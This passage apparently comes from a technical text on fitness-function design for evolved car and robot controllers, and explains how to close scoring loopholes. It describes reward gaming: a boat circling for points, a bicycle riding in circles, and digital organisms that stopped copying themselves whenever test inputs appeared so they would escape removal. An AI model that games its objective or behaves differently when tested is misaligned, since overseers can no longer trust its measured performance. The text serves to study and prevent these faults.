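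After ten runs with each measure, Shichel and Sipper took one driver from the best run of each and timed it over 100 races. The driver from Modified Race Time averaged 159.8 seconds per lap. The driver from Race Distance averaged 160.9, the same as the fastest human-written program that, like the evolved drivers, had no advance plan of the track. On 16 other tracks, where the winner of each race received 21 points, the time-based driver scored 215 points and the distance-based driver 186. The time-based driver did better in both tests, but comparing one driver from each group can't show which measure is better. The two measures should favour similar driving once cars can finish, since a car that laps in 160 seconds covers about a lap and a half in 250 seconds.

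Neither measure included damage. Both drivers took a little damage on every lap, which did not matter in a one-lap race. When Shichel and Sipper entered them in longer races, the drivers broke down after a few laps and finished none of them.

### A bicycle, a line follower and a boat

Reinforcement learning has produced old, well-known examples of the same faults. The mistakes were in the rewards, so they would be just as harmful in a fitness function.

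In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle first to balance and then to ride to a goal. Shaping means giving extra rewards for progress towards the desired behaviour. In their first experiments, the bicycle received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, so circling helped it balance.

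Let *d*ₜ be the distance to the goal at step *t*. A reward for approach alone adds up to

sum of max(0, *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁)

On a circle of radius *R*, with the goal far away, the bicycle gets closer by about 2*R* on one half and farther away by the same amount on the other. Only the first half counts, so each circle is worth 40 to 100 metres of progress. With signed progress, movement away from the goal counts as negative, and all the intermediate distances cancel:

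sum of (*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁) = *d*₀ − *d*_T

Here *d*_T is the distance at the end of the trial. Driving in a closed loop adds exactly zero to the score, whatever the loop's size or the agent's speed. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

Retellings of the case differ on where the bicycle circled. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes it riding in "tiny circles" near the start, while *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes it circling the goal. In both versions, the bicycle circled because riding away from the goal was not penalized.

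*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) considers the reward that defines a self-driving car's task, before any shaping rewards are added to give partial credit. A fitness function usually adds both kinds of reward into a single total. Selection then favours a point of partial credit as much as a point for real achievement, so partial credit needs the same scrutiny as the rest of the score.

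A real robot built from Lego also earned rewards without making progress along its path. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a collection of cases in which a system met the letter of its objective but not its purpose, the robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and was rewarded for staying on a marked path. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to follow the path round the curve. The robot had too few sensors to measure its position well enough for a progress reward, so the researchers added a reward for choosing the forward action instead. Signed progress is much easier to compute in a simulator, where the program tracks the exact position of every car.

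OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the program scored 20 per cent more than human players.

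Human drivers easily outscored the car in the box at Essex, but the boat scored more by circling than humans did by racing, so a better search would not have helped. Ordered checkpoints would have prevented the circling, because a target would earn nothing on the second hit until the boat had passed all the others.

OpenAI proposed remedies that don't require a new scoring rule. A program could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race, or people could rate its attempts. It could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, though OpenAI warns that it may learn the wrong lesson from them, such as that driving off the road is a minor matter. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included reward gaming in a set of small test environments that measure the learner's performance with a score hidden from it.

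### The car that spun in circles

Lists of AI mishaps often include a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. The evidence for this story is much weaker than for the bicycle or the boat.

The news site Mind Matters (2018) quotes the story as one line, dated 2017, from a list by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher. Backreaction's *Self-driving car rewarded for speed learns to spin in circles* (2018), a physics blog post from the same month, says the car was simulated and cites only a list of such cases. Branwen's essay traces the story one step further back, to Matt Kelcey, and describes a reinforcement learner in a self-driving car from Udacity, an online education company, but cites no paper. The essay is mainly about another famous story, in which a neural network meant to detect tanks learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Branwen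 concludes that the tank story probably never happened.

These accounts are not independent. Krakovna built the list partly from other people's collections, and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the list with entries up to 2021, credits Branwen for many of its rows. That copy still has the bicycle, the boat and the Lego robot, each with an original source, but omits the spinning car for unknown reasons.

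The story is still plausible. *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's project log, describes a real robot car that learned to steer from a single camera image and its own past actions while a separate program held its speed constant. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could have done forever given enough space. The hobbyist was not surprised, since circling was a correct solution to the problem as stated. In a simulator with realistic tyres, a car has to drive more slowly in a tight circle than on a straight, so a reward for speed favours circling mainly while the car can't yet take corners.

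The spinning car is therefore an anecdote with a named source but no published reward function, training details or results. It can illustrate the fault but doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

### Closing the loopholes

Each of the usual repairs closes some loopholes and leaves others open.

| Repair | Behaviour that no longer pays | Behaviour that may still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered checkpoints | Collecting the same target again and again | Getting near a checkpoint through a wall |
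| Signed progress along the track | Circling, shuttling and driving the wrong way | Leaving the road where the centre line bends back on itself |
| Visibility check | Collecting checkpoints through a wall | Hitting one visible checkpoint repeatedly, if order does not count |
| Cut-off when progress stops | Using up the trial by circling or waiting | Creeping forward just fast enough to keep the trial going |

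Ordered checkpoints are the easiest to add, since the program only has to store which one comes next. But giving partial credit based on straight-line distance to the next checkpoint brings back a version of the wall problem. On a hairpin, a car pushing against the inner wall can be closer to the next checkpoint than a car driving correctly round the bend. Measuring distance along the centre line avoids this.

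The fitness function should measure signed progress along the track, because a car driving properly on a winding road often has to move away from the goal. The calculation needs care at the start line. On the invented track, a car that rolls backwards over the line goes from position 1 to position 399, and a program that only subtracts the two positions would credit it with 398 metres. The program should treat any jump of more than half a lap as a crossing of the line and correct it by 400 metres, which turns the gain into a loss of 2 metres. Some designers may prefer to score the farthest point a car has reached. Circling earns nothing under that rule either, but a car loses nothing by turning back after reaching its farthest point.

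A visibility check gives credit for a checkpoint only if a straight line from the car to the checkpoint crosses no wall. The Essex simulator already contained most of the code for this, because its wall sensors checked whether any of eleven evenly spaced points along a line of up to 100 pixels lay in a wall. At full reach the points were 10 pixels apart, so the check could miss a thinner wall, and an exact intersection test would be safer. Another solution is to replace each checkpoint with a gate, a line across the road from wall to wall that the car has to cross in the forward direction. A car inside the Essex box would have earned nothing for getting close to such a gate.

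A cut-off ends the trial when a car has made no new progress for a set time. If the invented trials stopped after 5 seconds without a new farthest point, the circling car would last just over 6 seconds. Its path length would drop from 360 metres to 37, well below the beginner's 250, so even path length would rank the two correctly. The clock should restart only when the car passes its previous farthest point by a minimum amount. If any forward movement restarted it, the circling car would restart it on every circle.

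The cut-off also saves computing time, since a car stuck against a wall doesn't use up the rest of its trial. But it can remove useful variation. Togelius and Lucas also evolved fixed sequences of 500 commands, and many of the resulting cars stood almost still for a long time before they set off. A short limit would have given those cars the same score as cars that never moved.

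## Rewarding speed and smooth driving

A distance score doesn't measure how a car drives. A designer who also cares about speed, smoothness or clearance from the walls can include a term for each, but must then combine the terms into the single number the algorithm needs. Multiplying the terms leads to very different populations than adding them, because a zero in any term makes the whole product zero, while in a sum a car can make up for failing completely at one thing by doing well at the others.

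### Three terms multiplied

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved neural networks that drove a real robot along a corridor without touching the walls. The robot, a Khepera, is a disc 55 millimetres across. Each of its two wheels has its own motor and can turn in either direction. Eight infrared sensors respond to nearby objects, six of them at the front and two at the back. The corridor was a closed loop, 8 to 12 centimetres wide, in a box of about 80 by 50 centimetres. Each of the 80 controllers in the population drove for 80 steps of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds, and earned at every step

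Φ = *V* (1 − √Δ*v*) (1 − *i*)

Here *V* is the average speed of the two wheels regardless of direction, Δ*v* is the difference between their speeds with backward counted as negative, and *i* is the highest sensor reading. All three range from 0 to 1. The trial score is the average of Φ over all steps.

The three factors reward speed, straight driving and clearance from the walls. None of them measures whether the robot gets anywhere. Removing one at a time shows what each prevents:

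- **Without the speed factor**, the best robot parks in open space. Its wheels have no difference in speed and its sensors detect nothing, so both remaining factors equal 1.
- **Without the straightness factor**, the best robot spins on the spot, away from the walls. Its wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions, so *V* is 1 although the robot goes nowhere.
- **Without the clearance factor**, a robot can drive straight into a wall. It earns full marks on the way, and continues to earn them after the collision if its wheels slip. Even if the wheels stall, a dash along the longest side of the box could last 9 of the 24 seconds and earn nearly 0.4.

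A robot that parks, spins or pushes against a wall scores zero under the full product, but 2 out of 3 under a plain sum of the same terms. The two drivers in the table are invented for comparison.

| Behaviour | Speed | Straightness | Clearance | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking in open space | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spinning in open space | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pushing against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
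| Clumsy driver | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| Good driver | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 2.1 |

When the terms are summed, the clumsy driver ranks below a robot that never moves, and no choice of weights would rank it above all three useless behaviours. If the weights add up to 3, those behaviours average 2 points whatever the individual weights are, so at least one of them always earns 2 or more. The clumsy driver earns at most 1.8, because none of its terms exceeds 0.6.

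The designer has to multiply the factors at every step. A robot that parks for half the trial and spins for the other half, always in open space, scores zero at each step. But if the designer averaged each factor over the trial and then multiplied the averages, the robot would get 0.5 for speed, 0.5 for straightness and 1 for clearance. Its score would be 0.25, higher than the clumsy driver's 0.14.

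Ordinary weights also have no effect in a product, because doubling one factor doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. To make a factor matter more, the designer has to change its shape, as the square root does here. With the root, a difference of 0.01 between the wheel speeds lowers a robot's score by 10 per cent, and a difference of 0.25 halves it. Without the root, the same differences would lower the score by 1 and 25 per cent. The root therefore penalises even slight curves heavily, which suits a corridor better than a winding racetrack.

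Multiplying factors can cause two problems. If every controller in the first population scores zero on at least one factor, they all get a total score of zero and the bootstrap problem returns. Two negative factors also multiply to a positive number, so a car that drives backwards and has a negative smoothness score would earn a good total score. To prevent this, each factor needs a lower limit of zero.

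### What the robots did

In the first generations, the best robots moved straight ahead at about 2 millimetres per second, while most of the others rotated in place. The top speed was 80 millimetres per second, so the best robots had a *V* of about 0.025 and could score no more than that. The straightness factor gave a robot spinning at full speed a score of zero. Without that factor, it could have scored up to 40 times as much as the slow, straight-moving robots, and spinning robots would probably have taken over the population.

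By about the 50th generation, after about 32 hours at 39 minutes per generation, the best robots drove smoothly round the whole corridor without ever bumping into the walls. Over the next 50 generations only their speed increased. It levelled off at 48 millimetres per second in open stretches and rose no further in a run extended to 200 generations.

Floreano and Mondada attribute the limit to the robot's reaction time. The network received new sensor readings only every 300 milliseconds. At its full speed of 80 millimetres per second, the robot would have covered 24 millimetres between readings, and in the narrowest parts of the corridor it had only about 12 millimetres to spare on each side. The speed factor *V* alone would have favoured full speed, but a robot going faster than 48 millimetres per second would often have hit a wall before it could respond. The compromise resulted from the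 other factors, the width of the corridor and the timing of the sensors, and the designers did not have to work it out in advance.

The function also rewards forward and backward driving equally, but in every run the robots evolved to drive with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way got stuck in corners or failed to detect a wall beside them, and soon disappeared from the population. The clearance factor alone might not have eliminated them, because *i* comes from the robot's own sensors and stays low when a wall is in a blind spot.

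The pair had chosen quantities that the robot could measure on board, so that it could in principle keep learning anywhere without an outside observer. In a simulator, a designer can score things that the controller never receives. In *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Koutnik, Cuccu and colleagues (2013) evolved networks of more than a million weights that drive in TORCS from video images alone. These networks don't receive the car's position on the track, but a fitness function can still use it.

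### Dropping the straightness term

In a later experiment, reported in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada deliberately removed the straightness factor and scored only *V* (1 − *i*). They noted that a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning in place far from the walls, but a change in the robot's circumstances discouraged this.

The robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds. A black patch in one corner of the arena, under a small tower of lamps, recharged it instantly. The trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, and the program always divided the total score by 150. A robot that spun in the middle of the arena ran out of power after 50 steps and scored at most 50/150, or 0.33. A robot that kept recharging could run for all 150 steps, and the pair estimated that it could score at most 0.7 in practice.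 Steps spent on the patch added nothing to the total, so a robot could not score by parking there.

After 240 generations, or ten days, the best robot crossed the arena in nearly straight lines at almost full speed. It returned to the patch when about a tenth of its charge was left. No term rewarded straight driving or recharging, but in this arena the battery's limited charge largely replaced the missing factor in selecting for straight driving.

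The method worked less well in harder surroundings. When the pair put obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots did not learn to reach the patch regularly. Even when they added the obstacles after the robots had learned to find the patch, the best robots reached it from only a few starting positions. The simpler function required the designers to know less about the solution, but it made evolution depend more on the arena.

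Floreano and Mondada criticised their own earlier function because they thought it dictated the robot's behaviour. Nelson and colleagues similarly complain that many of the field's experiments on simple tasks, such as obstacle avoidance, used complex functions that pushed evolution towards a solution the designer already knew.

### A sum with a bonus for finishing

Sums are more useful when one achievement only makes sense after another, as a fast lap does after a complete lap. O'Connor, Lorentzen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies*, used NEAT to evolve racing controllers in a two-dimensional space game. The vehicle is a spaceship with thrust and inertia, not a car, but it has to get round a walled circuit as fast as possible, and touching a wall ends the trial. Its score from one starting point is

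*C*^1.1 + min(*B*, 50) + (*T* + 75)^1.2

where the program adds the last term only if the ship completes the lap. *C* is the percentage of the circuit completed and *B* is a bonus for speed. *T* is the number of seconds by which the ship beats a target time taken from earlier runs, and it is negative if the ship is slower. The final fitness adds up the scores from two starting points.

Putting numbers into the formula shows how the terms trade off against each other:

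| Ship | Completion | Speed bonus | Lap time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 60%, full bonus | 90 | 50 | 0 | 140 |
| Stops at 90%, no bonus | 141 | 0 | 0 | 141 |
| Finishes on target time, no bonus | 158 | 0 | 178 | 336 |
| Finishes on target time, full bonus | 158 | 50 | 178 | 386 |
| Finishes 10 seconds faster, full bonus | 158 | 50 | 207 | 415 |

A ship that finishes on target time with no bonus scores well over twice as much as one that stops at 60 per cent with the full bonus. Most of the difference comes from the lap-time term, and most of that term comes from the constant 75. Without the 75, finishing on target would add nothing to the completion score, and a slower lap would mean raising a negative number to the power 1.2, which has no real value.

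With it, even a finisher with no bonus outranks every ship that fails to finish, if its lap is at most about 49 seconds slower than the target. The sum therefore gives nearly the same ordering as Shichel and Sipper's rule, but as a single number.

The ordering is less strict among ships that do not finish. A fast ship that stops at 60 per cent scores almost the same as a slow one that reaches 90 per cent. The speed bonus starts with the first frames of the trial and only the lap-time term requires completion, although O'Connor and colleagues describe the function as putting completion before speed.

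### The cap, the stall rule and the exponents

The speed bonus grows with every frame in which the ship is making progress at a speed above 1.0, by

speed^1.1 / 250

At a steady speed of 10, a ship collects about 0.05 bonus points per frame and reaches the cap of 50 after roughly 1,000 frames. Without the cap, the ship that stops at 60 per cent could match the ship that finishes on target time by collecting 246 bonus points on the way. The cap prevents this, however long the ship flies.

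A faster ship covers a given stretch in fewer frames, so its total bonus for the stretch is proportional to speed^1.1 / speed, or speed^0.1, and doubling the speed raises the bonus by only about 7 per cent. Above the minimum speed, the term therefore measures path length more than speed, and a ship that weaves from side to side as it advances earns more than one that takes the shortest line. This also makes the first two rows of the table extreme cases, since a ship that gets to 90 per cent at any reasonable speed would have collected a good part of the bonus.

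The cap limits how much a ship can gain by weaving. For a ship that finishes on target, 50 points are worth as much as lapping 17 seconds faster, so the bonus is still substantial, but any further weaving earns nothing and loses time. Nelson and colleagues describe a plateau in late generations as the usual sign that a fitness function can no longer distinguish between controllers. A cap deliberately creates a plateau in one term, which is safe only if another term still separates the controllers that have reached it. Here, lap time separates the ships that finish, and completion separates those that don't.

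The stall rule ends a trial after three seconds without progress, which stops ships that wait or circle. The cap deals with ships that keep advancing but do so wastefully.

The exponent of 1.1 on completion rewards late progress more than early progress, although O'Connor and colleagues say it emphasises early improvements. The first per cent of the circuit is worth 1 point and the last is worth 1.74, because any exponent above 1 makes each further step worth more than the one before. An exponent below 1 would have favoured early progress. The exponent of 1.2 on lap time is meant to make further time savings more valuable, but does so only slightly. A second saved is worth about 2.8 points at the target time and 3 points when the ship is already 15 seconds faster. The exponent's main effect is to make a second count for nearly three times as much as it would without one.

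### Five trials

O'Connor and colleagues ran the experiment five times, with 200 networks and 1,000 generations in each trial. The first complete laps appeared between generations 132 and 426. Until then, the lap-time term was zero for every ship, and selection depended only on completion and the speed bonus.

| | Mean first completed lap | Mean best lap | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point A | 58.3 s | 42.5 s | 27.1% |
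| Starting point B | 59.1 s | 45.9 s | 22.3% |

The smallest improvement was 14.1 per cent and the largest 32.8 per cent, both in the same trial from different starting points. Nine of the ten best laps came in the last generation and the remaining one came two generations earlier, so the ships were probably still getting faster when the runs ended.

The best ships entered corners wide, cut across the inside and left wide, as racing drivers do. Rewarding lap time was enough to select for this line, although no term in the fitness function described it. The circuit's waypoints, which the program used to calculate completion, lay along a slower path, but ships did not have to touch them.

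These percentages compare each population with its own first successful lap, which is a low standard. O'Connor and colleagues did not time a human player or a hand-written program on the circuit, and did not repeat the trials without the cap, the stall rule or the exponents. The results show that the full function can produce fast laps, but not whether a simpler one would have done as well.

### Penalties for rough driving

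Designers can also subtract points for driving they dislike. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) describes a TORCS experiment that rewarded cars for the distance they covered in 50,000 simulation steps, about 200 seconds, and penalised them for leaving the track and for tailspins. These penalties apply only to particular failures. A broader penalty for rough driving, such as one based on how much the steering changes from step to step, applies throughout the trial and is easier to get wrong.

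Penalising jerky steering can favour cars that never steer, because they are the smoothest drivers possible. On the invented track of the previous chapter, a car that holds its wheels straight makes about 72 metres of centre-line progress before it runs into the outside of the first bend. The beginner covers 250 metres but jerks the wheel all the way. At one point per metre, a deduction of more than 178 points ranks the beginner below the car that never steers, and evolution starts to remove the ability to steer. The same deduction would hardly matter to the skilled car, which covers 840 metres. Fixed deductions affect weak drivers most because they have the least distance to lose and are usually the roughest.

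Multiplying distance by a smoothness factor makes the penalty proportional to the distance. If the score is distance × (1 − roughness), with roughness between 0 and 1, the beginner scores higher than the car that never steers as long as the beginner's roughness is below 0.71. The fitness function can instead give a bonus for smoothness only after a complete lap, as O'Connor and colleagues do for lap time. Cars that are still learning to take corners are then not penalized for steering roughly.

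In *Application of Neuroevolution in Autonomous Cars*, Sainath, Vignesh and colleagues (2020) scored simulated road cars by distance, but counted a frame only if the car was moving within 10 degrees of the direction it pointed. The rule was meant to stop cars from over-correcting and from gaming the score. It acts as a stricter multiplier, either 1 or 0, so a car earns nothing while it slides sideways, even if the slide is the fastest way round a bend.

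A car that drives in circles without skidding passes the angle test, because it always moves roughly where it points. Sainath and colleagues define the score as distance in the direction of the course, which would exclude circling. But their formula multiplies speed by time, so a program that followed it literally would give the circling car full credit.

In the same study, Sainath and colleagues warn that rewarding a driving style can slow evolution. With a simple fitness function, the cars learned to get round the course in very few generations. When the function was changed to favour a certain style of cornering or a certain speed, evolution took "drastically more generations". They give no figures for this comparison. Their supporting figures compare two kinds of car. Front-wheel-drive cars needed 12 to 38 generations to complete the course without crashing, and rear-wheel-drive cars,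 which slide more easily, needed 97 to 225. These figures show that a car that is harder to control takes longer to master, but they are little evidence of how much an extra term in the fitness function slows evolution.

The observation is still plausible, because a preference for a style rules out many controllers that would otherwise have scored well, so fewer mutations count as improvements. Some habits may also appear without any reward. In some runs, Sainath and colleagues' cars kept to one side of the road by chance, and the researchers suggest that a designer could encourage such a habit by changing the fitness function afterwards. A designer can first use the simple function to evolve cars that get round the course, then add a term for style only if their driving needs one.

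## Starting positions, tracks, luck and simulator faults

The starting position, the track and how the simulator handles collisions all affect which controllers score highest, so they are part of the fitness function even if they do not appear in its formula.

Let *s*(*c*, *e*) be the score of controller *c* under test conditions *e*. A designer usually wants a high average over all the conditions the car might meet, but the algorithm can only average over the *n* conditions it tests:

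score(*c*) = [*s*(*c*, *e*₁) + … + *s*(*c*, *e*ₙ)] / *n*

If every trial starts the same way on the same track, *n* is effectively 1, and selection favours whatever works in that one case.

### One starting position or many

Togelius and Lucas evolved every type of controller under two sets of conditions. In one, the car always started at the same point, facing straight along the track. In the other, the program shifted the start at random by up to 10 pixels across the track and 30 pixels along it, turned the car by up to 30 degrees either way, and averaged the scores of three such trials. The table gives the average score of the best individuals from ten runs.

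| What the controller receives | Fixed start | Random starts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed list of 500 commands) | 2.23 | 1.36 | −39% |
| The clock | 2.72 | 0.17 | −94% |
| A preferred speed and heading for each square of the track | 1.16 | 0.16 | −86% |
| Position, velocity, speed and orientation | 2.94 | 1.84 | −37% |
| Speed, wall sensors and checkpoint sensor | 13.59 | 12.4 | −9% |
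| Speed and checkpoint sensor | 11.76 | 7.02 | −40% |
| Speed and wall sensors | 10.97 | 11.33 | +3% |

The clock controller is a neural network whose only inputs are the elapsed time and a constant. In most runs from the fixed start, the evolved network accelerated the car into the walls at the right angle and speed to bounce it round a little more than half the track. The network gave the same command for several hundred steps and changed it only once or twice per trial.

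The bouncing routine works from only one starting position. A car that starts 30 degrees off course is 50 pixels to one side after driving 100 pixels, so it hits a different part of the wall at a different angle. The network receives no information about the error, so it cannot correct it. Populations that evolved with random starts never developed a bouncing routine, and their cars mostly drove in circles.

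Cars with wall and checkpoint sensors could correct for a bad start, but they scored 9 per cent less under random starts because they slowed down in corners. Togelius and Lucas explain that these cars had to drive more cautiously to avoid getting stuck on a wall.

The starting conditions also changed the ranking of the sensors. From the fixed start, cars without wall sensors outscored cars without the checkpoint sensor, so a designer might have decided to leave out the wall sensors. Under random starts, cars without wall sensors often got stuck on a wall and scored 4.3 points less than cars without the checkpoint sensor.

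Only the cars without the checkpoint sensor scored higher with random starts. With the fixed start, these cars often had all three wall sensors set to long range and pointing about 20 degrees left of straight ahead, and they followed the outer wall at high speed. With random starts, they often had one long-range sensor pointing forward and two medium-range sensors pointing about 45 and 90 degrees to the left, and they followed the wall carefully without touching it.

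Togelius and Lucas do not explain why the score rose. One possible reason is that three sensors pointing the same way were good enough for a single familiar route, so the fixed-start populations settled on them early and small mutations stopped helping. Random starts would have put cars where that arrangement failed, which favoured spreading the sensors out, and the wider view may eventually have allowed better driving. But the rise is only 0.36 points, or 7 per cent of a lap, and could be chance.

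Togelius and Lucas consider the random-start scores the better guide to how well a controller would drive a physical car, because nobody can place one in exactly the same position every time.

### Other patterns in the test

O'Connor and colleagues tested each of their racing ships from two starting points to prevent what they call first-turn bias. A population that always starts in the same place can adapt too closely to the first part of the course, which delays the first complete lap. Both starting points lie on straights, but the first bend after each turns in a different direction. In one of the five trials, ships first completed the circuit from point B in generation 224 and from point A in generation 307. O'Connor and colleagues ran no population with only one starting point, so the benefit of the second is unknown.

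Because the fitness function adds the two scores, success from one start can make up for failure from the other. Under this formula, a ship that finishes on target time from A with the full speed bonus, but crashes immediately from B, scores about 386. A ship that gets 90 per cent of the way round from both starts, also with full bonuses, scores 382. Taking the lower score instead would give the first ship 0 and the second 191, but a ship would then gain nothing from improving on any start except its hardest.

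Evolution can also exploit features of a test that the designer did not consider. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such surprises from the researchers who encountered them. In one, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping they would evolve new ways of walking or crawling. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, converting their initial height into speed. Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began. A racing simulator that starts cars at the top of a slope could reward a similar trick.

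In another case, simulated animals had to learn which objects were edible and which were poisonous. The program always alternated food and poison, and evolution produced networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order. A track whose bends always alternate between left and right could similarly reward agents that alternate their steering without sensing the track.

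### Tracks the population has not seen

A population evolved on one track can still adapt to that track even with random starts. Togelius and Lucas suggest scoring each car on several tracks and using different tracks for the final test.

Milvydas trained three drivers on E-Track 2, one of the tightest tracks in TORCS, with random starting positions, and then had them drive one lap on each of three unfamiliar tracks. The first driver was evolved with NEAT, and the second was trained with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a reinforcement learning method. The third was a hybrid, in which DDPG continued to train a network that NEAT had evolved. A program supplied with TORCS drove the same tracks. An asterisk marks a lap on which the car touched a wall.

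| Track | Length | NEAT | DDPG | Hybrid | Supplied program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Track 2 (training) | 3,148 m | 2:12 | 1:47 | 1:43 | 1:57* |
| E-Track 5 | 1,622 m | 1:00 | 0:51 | 0:44 | 0:39 |
| Alpine 1 | 6,356 m | 4:15 | 3:30* | 3:17* | 2:49* |
| Forza | 5,748 m | 3:59 | did not finish | did not finish | did not finish |

The NEAT driver was the slowest on every track that the others finished, but it was the only one to complete the Forza track and it never touched a wall. Milvydas credits the broad search of an evolving population. The lap times suggest a simpler explanation, that the car drove slowly everywhere. It averaged between 24 and 27 metres per second on all four tracks, although E-Track 5 is a wide oval with room to go faster. The supplied program averaged 27 metres per second on the training track and 42 on the oval.

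The fitness function rewarded speed along the track and deducted points for leaving it or hitting a wall. On a tight track, those deductions favour a cautious pace, and the population never could learn when it was safe to drive faster. The Forza result could also be luck, because there was only one test lap per track. Milvydas lists training on a single track as a limitation and recommends using several.

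In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019), Risi and Stanley gave every car a new, randomly generated track at each evaluation. The cars, which drove from images of 64 by 64 pixels, gained 100/*N* points for each of the track's *N* tiles they visited and lost 0.1 points per frame. No controller could do well by memorising a track, but some cars got easier tracks than others, so the scores depended partly on luck.

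### The arithmetic of luck

Suppose 100 drivers are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will be about 2.51σ above the drivers' shared true value. If each driver's score is the average of *n* independent trials, the standard deviation and this expected excess both shrink by a factor of √*n*. With three trials, the expected excess is 2.51σ / √3, or about 1.45σ.

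| Trials per car | Expected excess of the best score | Trials per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51σ | 100 |
| 3 | 1.45σ | 300 |
| 10 | 0.79σ | 1,000 |
| 25 | 0.50σ | 2,500 |

If the true score is 12 points and σ is 2, the winner appears to be worth 17 points after one trial and 14.9 after three. The excess also grows as the run gets longer. Over 100 generations of 100 equally good cars, the best of the 10,000 single-trial scores would be about 3.85σ too high. The car with the record score is therefore a poor choice of final driver.

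When the drivers differ in skill, part of the winner's lead is due to skill. If skill and the luck of a single trial vary by the same amount, that part is half, as with regressional Goodhart. Averaging *n* trials raises it to *n*/(*n* + 1), which is three quarters with three trials and 95 per cent with twenty.

The remedy that needs the fewest trials is to re-test only the best cars. Risi and Stanley ran the top three of each generation 20 more times and averaged the results. They then gave the car with the best average an infinite score so that it was certain to survive. In a population of 100, this takes 60 extra trials, while running every car 20 times takes 2,000. If the three cars are equally good, the winner's new average will exceed its true value by only about 0.19σ. Re-testing can't help a good driver whose bad luck kept it out of the top three. After training, Risi and Stanley also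 tested each generation's champion on 100 random tracks.

Cars that survive unchanged into the next generation also need new scores. Otherwise, a car with one lucky result can keep its place until another car beats it. The Essex algorithm avoided this by evaluating the whole population in every generation, including the two cars it protected from mutation.

A car's offspring can inherit its tendency to take risks, though not its lucky score. Suppose steady cars always score 12, while reckless cars score 16 in 60 per cent of trials and crash in the rest, scoring 3. The reckless cars average only 10.8. But if they are a small minority and the algorithm keeps the better half of the population after a single trial, 60 per cent of them survive and leave two copies each, so their number grows by 20 per cent each generation. If the algorithm instead averages each car's score over three trials, a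 reckless car outranks the steady ones only if it avoids crashing in all three, which happens 22 per cent of the time. The number of reckless cars then falls by more than half each generation.

Lehman and colleagues report a case of successful gambling among self-copying computer programs. Charles Ofria wanted to study how the programs coped with mutations, so he tried to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. He measured the mutants' speed in a separate test environment that always supplied the same inputs. Some programs evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs, so they escaped removal.

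When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking the programs' copying speed along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

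### How many conditions, and how often to change them

A car's score depends on its general skill, on how easy the conditions are for all cars, and on how well the conditions happen to suit that car. If every car gets its own random start, differences in difficulty distort the ranking. In *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore tested all controllers in a generation under the same set of random conditions. An easy start then raises every car's score without changing the ranking.

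The set also has to change during the run. Otherwise the population adapts to the particular conditions in the set, just as the clock cars adapted to their one starting position.

Pagliuca and Nolfi measured the effect on a different control problem, balancing two poles on a cart. They scored performance as the fraction of time the poles stayed up, averaged over 500 new starting states. With a simple evolutionary algorithm and 20 test conditions, performance was 0.04 if the conditions never changed, 0.34 if they changed every ten generations and 0.15 if they changed every generation. A more advanced algorithm, which evolves a normal distribution of networks, did slightly better with changes every generation (0.57) than with none (0.52). NEAT did poorly at every rate of change.

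They also varied the number of test conditions while keeping the total number of trials the same. The more advanced algorithm scored 0.09 with one condition, 0.51 with 10, 0.61 with 100 and 0.52 with 1,000. Testing each controller more often makes the scores used for selection more reliable but allows fewer generations.

In their TORCS racing experiment, Pagliuca and Nolfi tested each car from three random points on one circuit and changed the points every 20 generations. Moving the start also varies the speed at which a car reaches each bend. They re-tested the best car of each generation in 25 further trials to choose the best driver of the run. In their balancing experiments, the best controller sometimes appeared midway through a run or even earlier, so re-testing only the last generation would have missed it.

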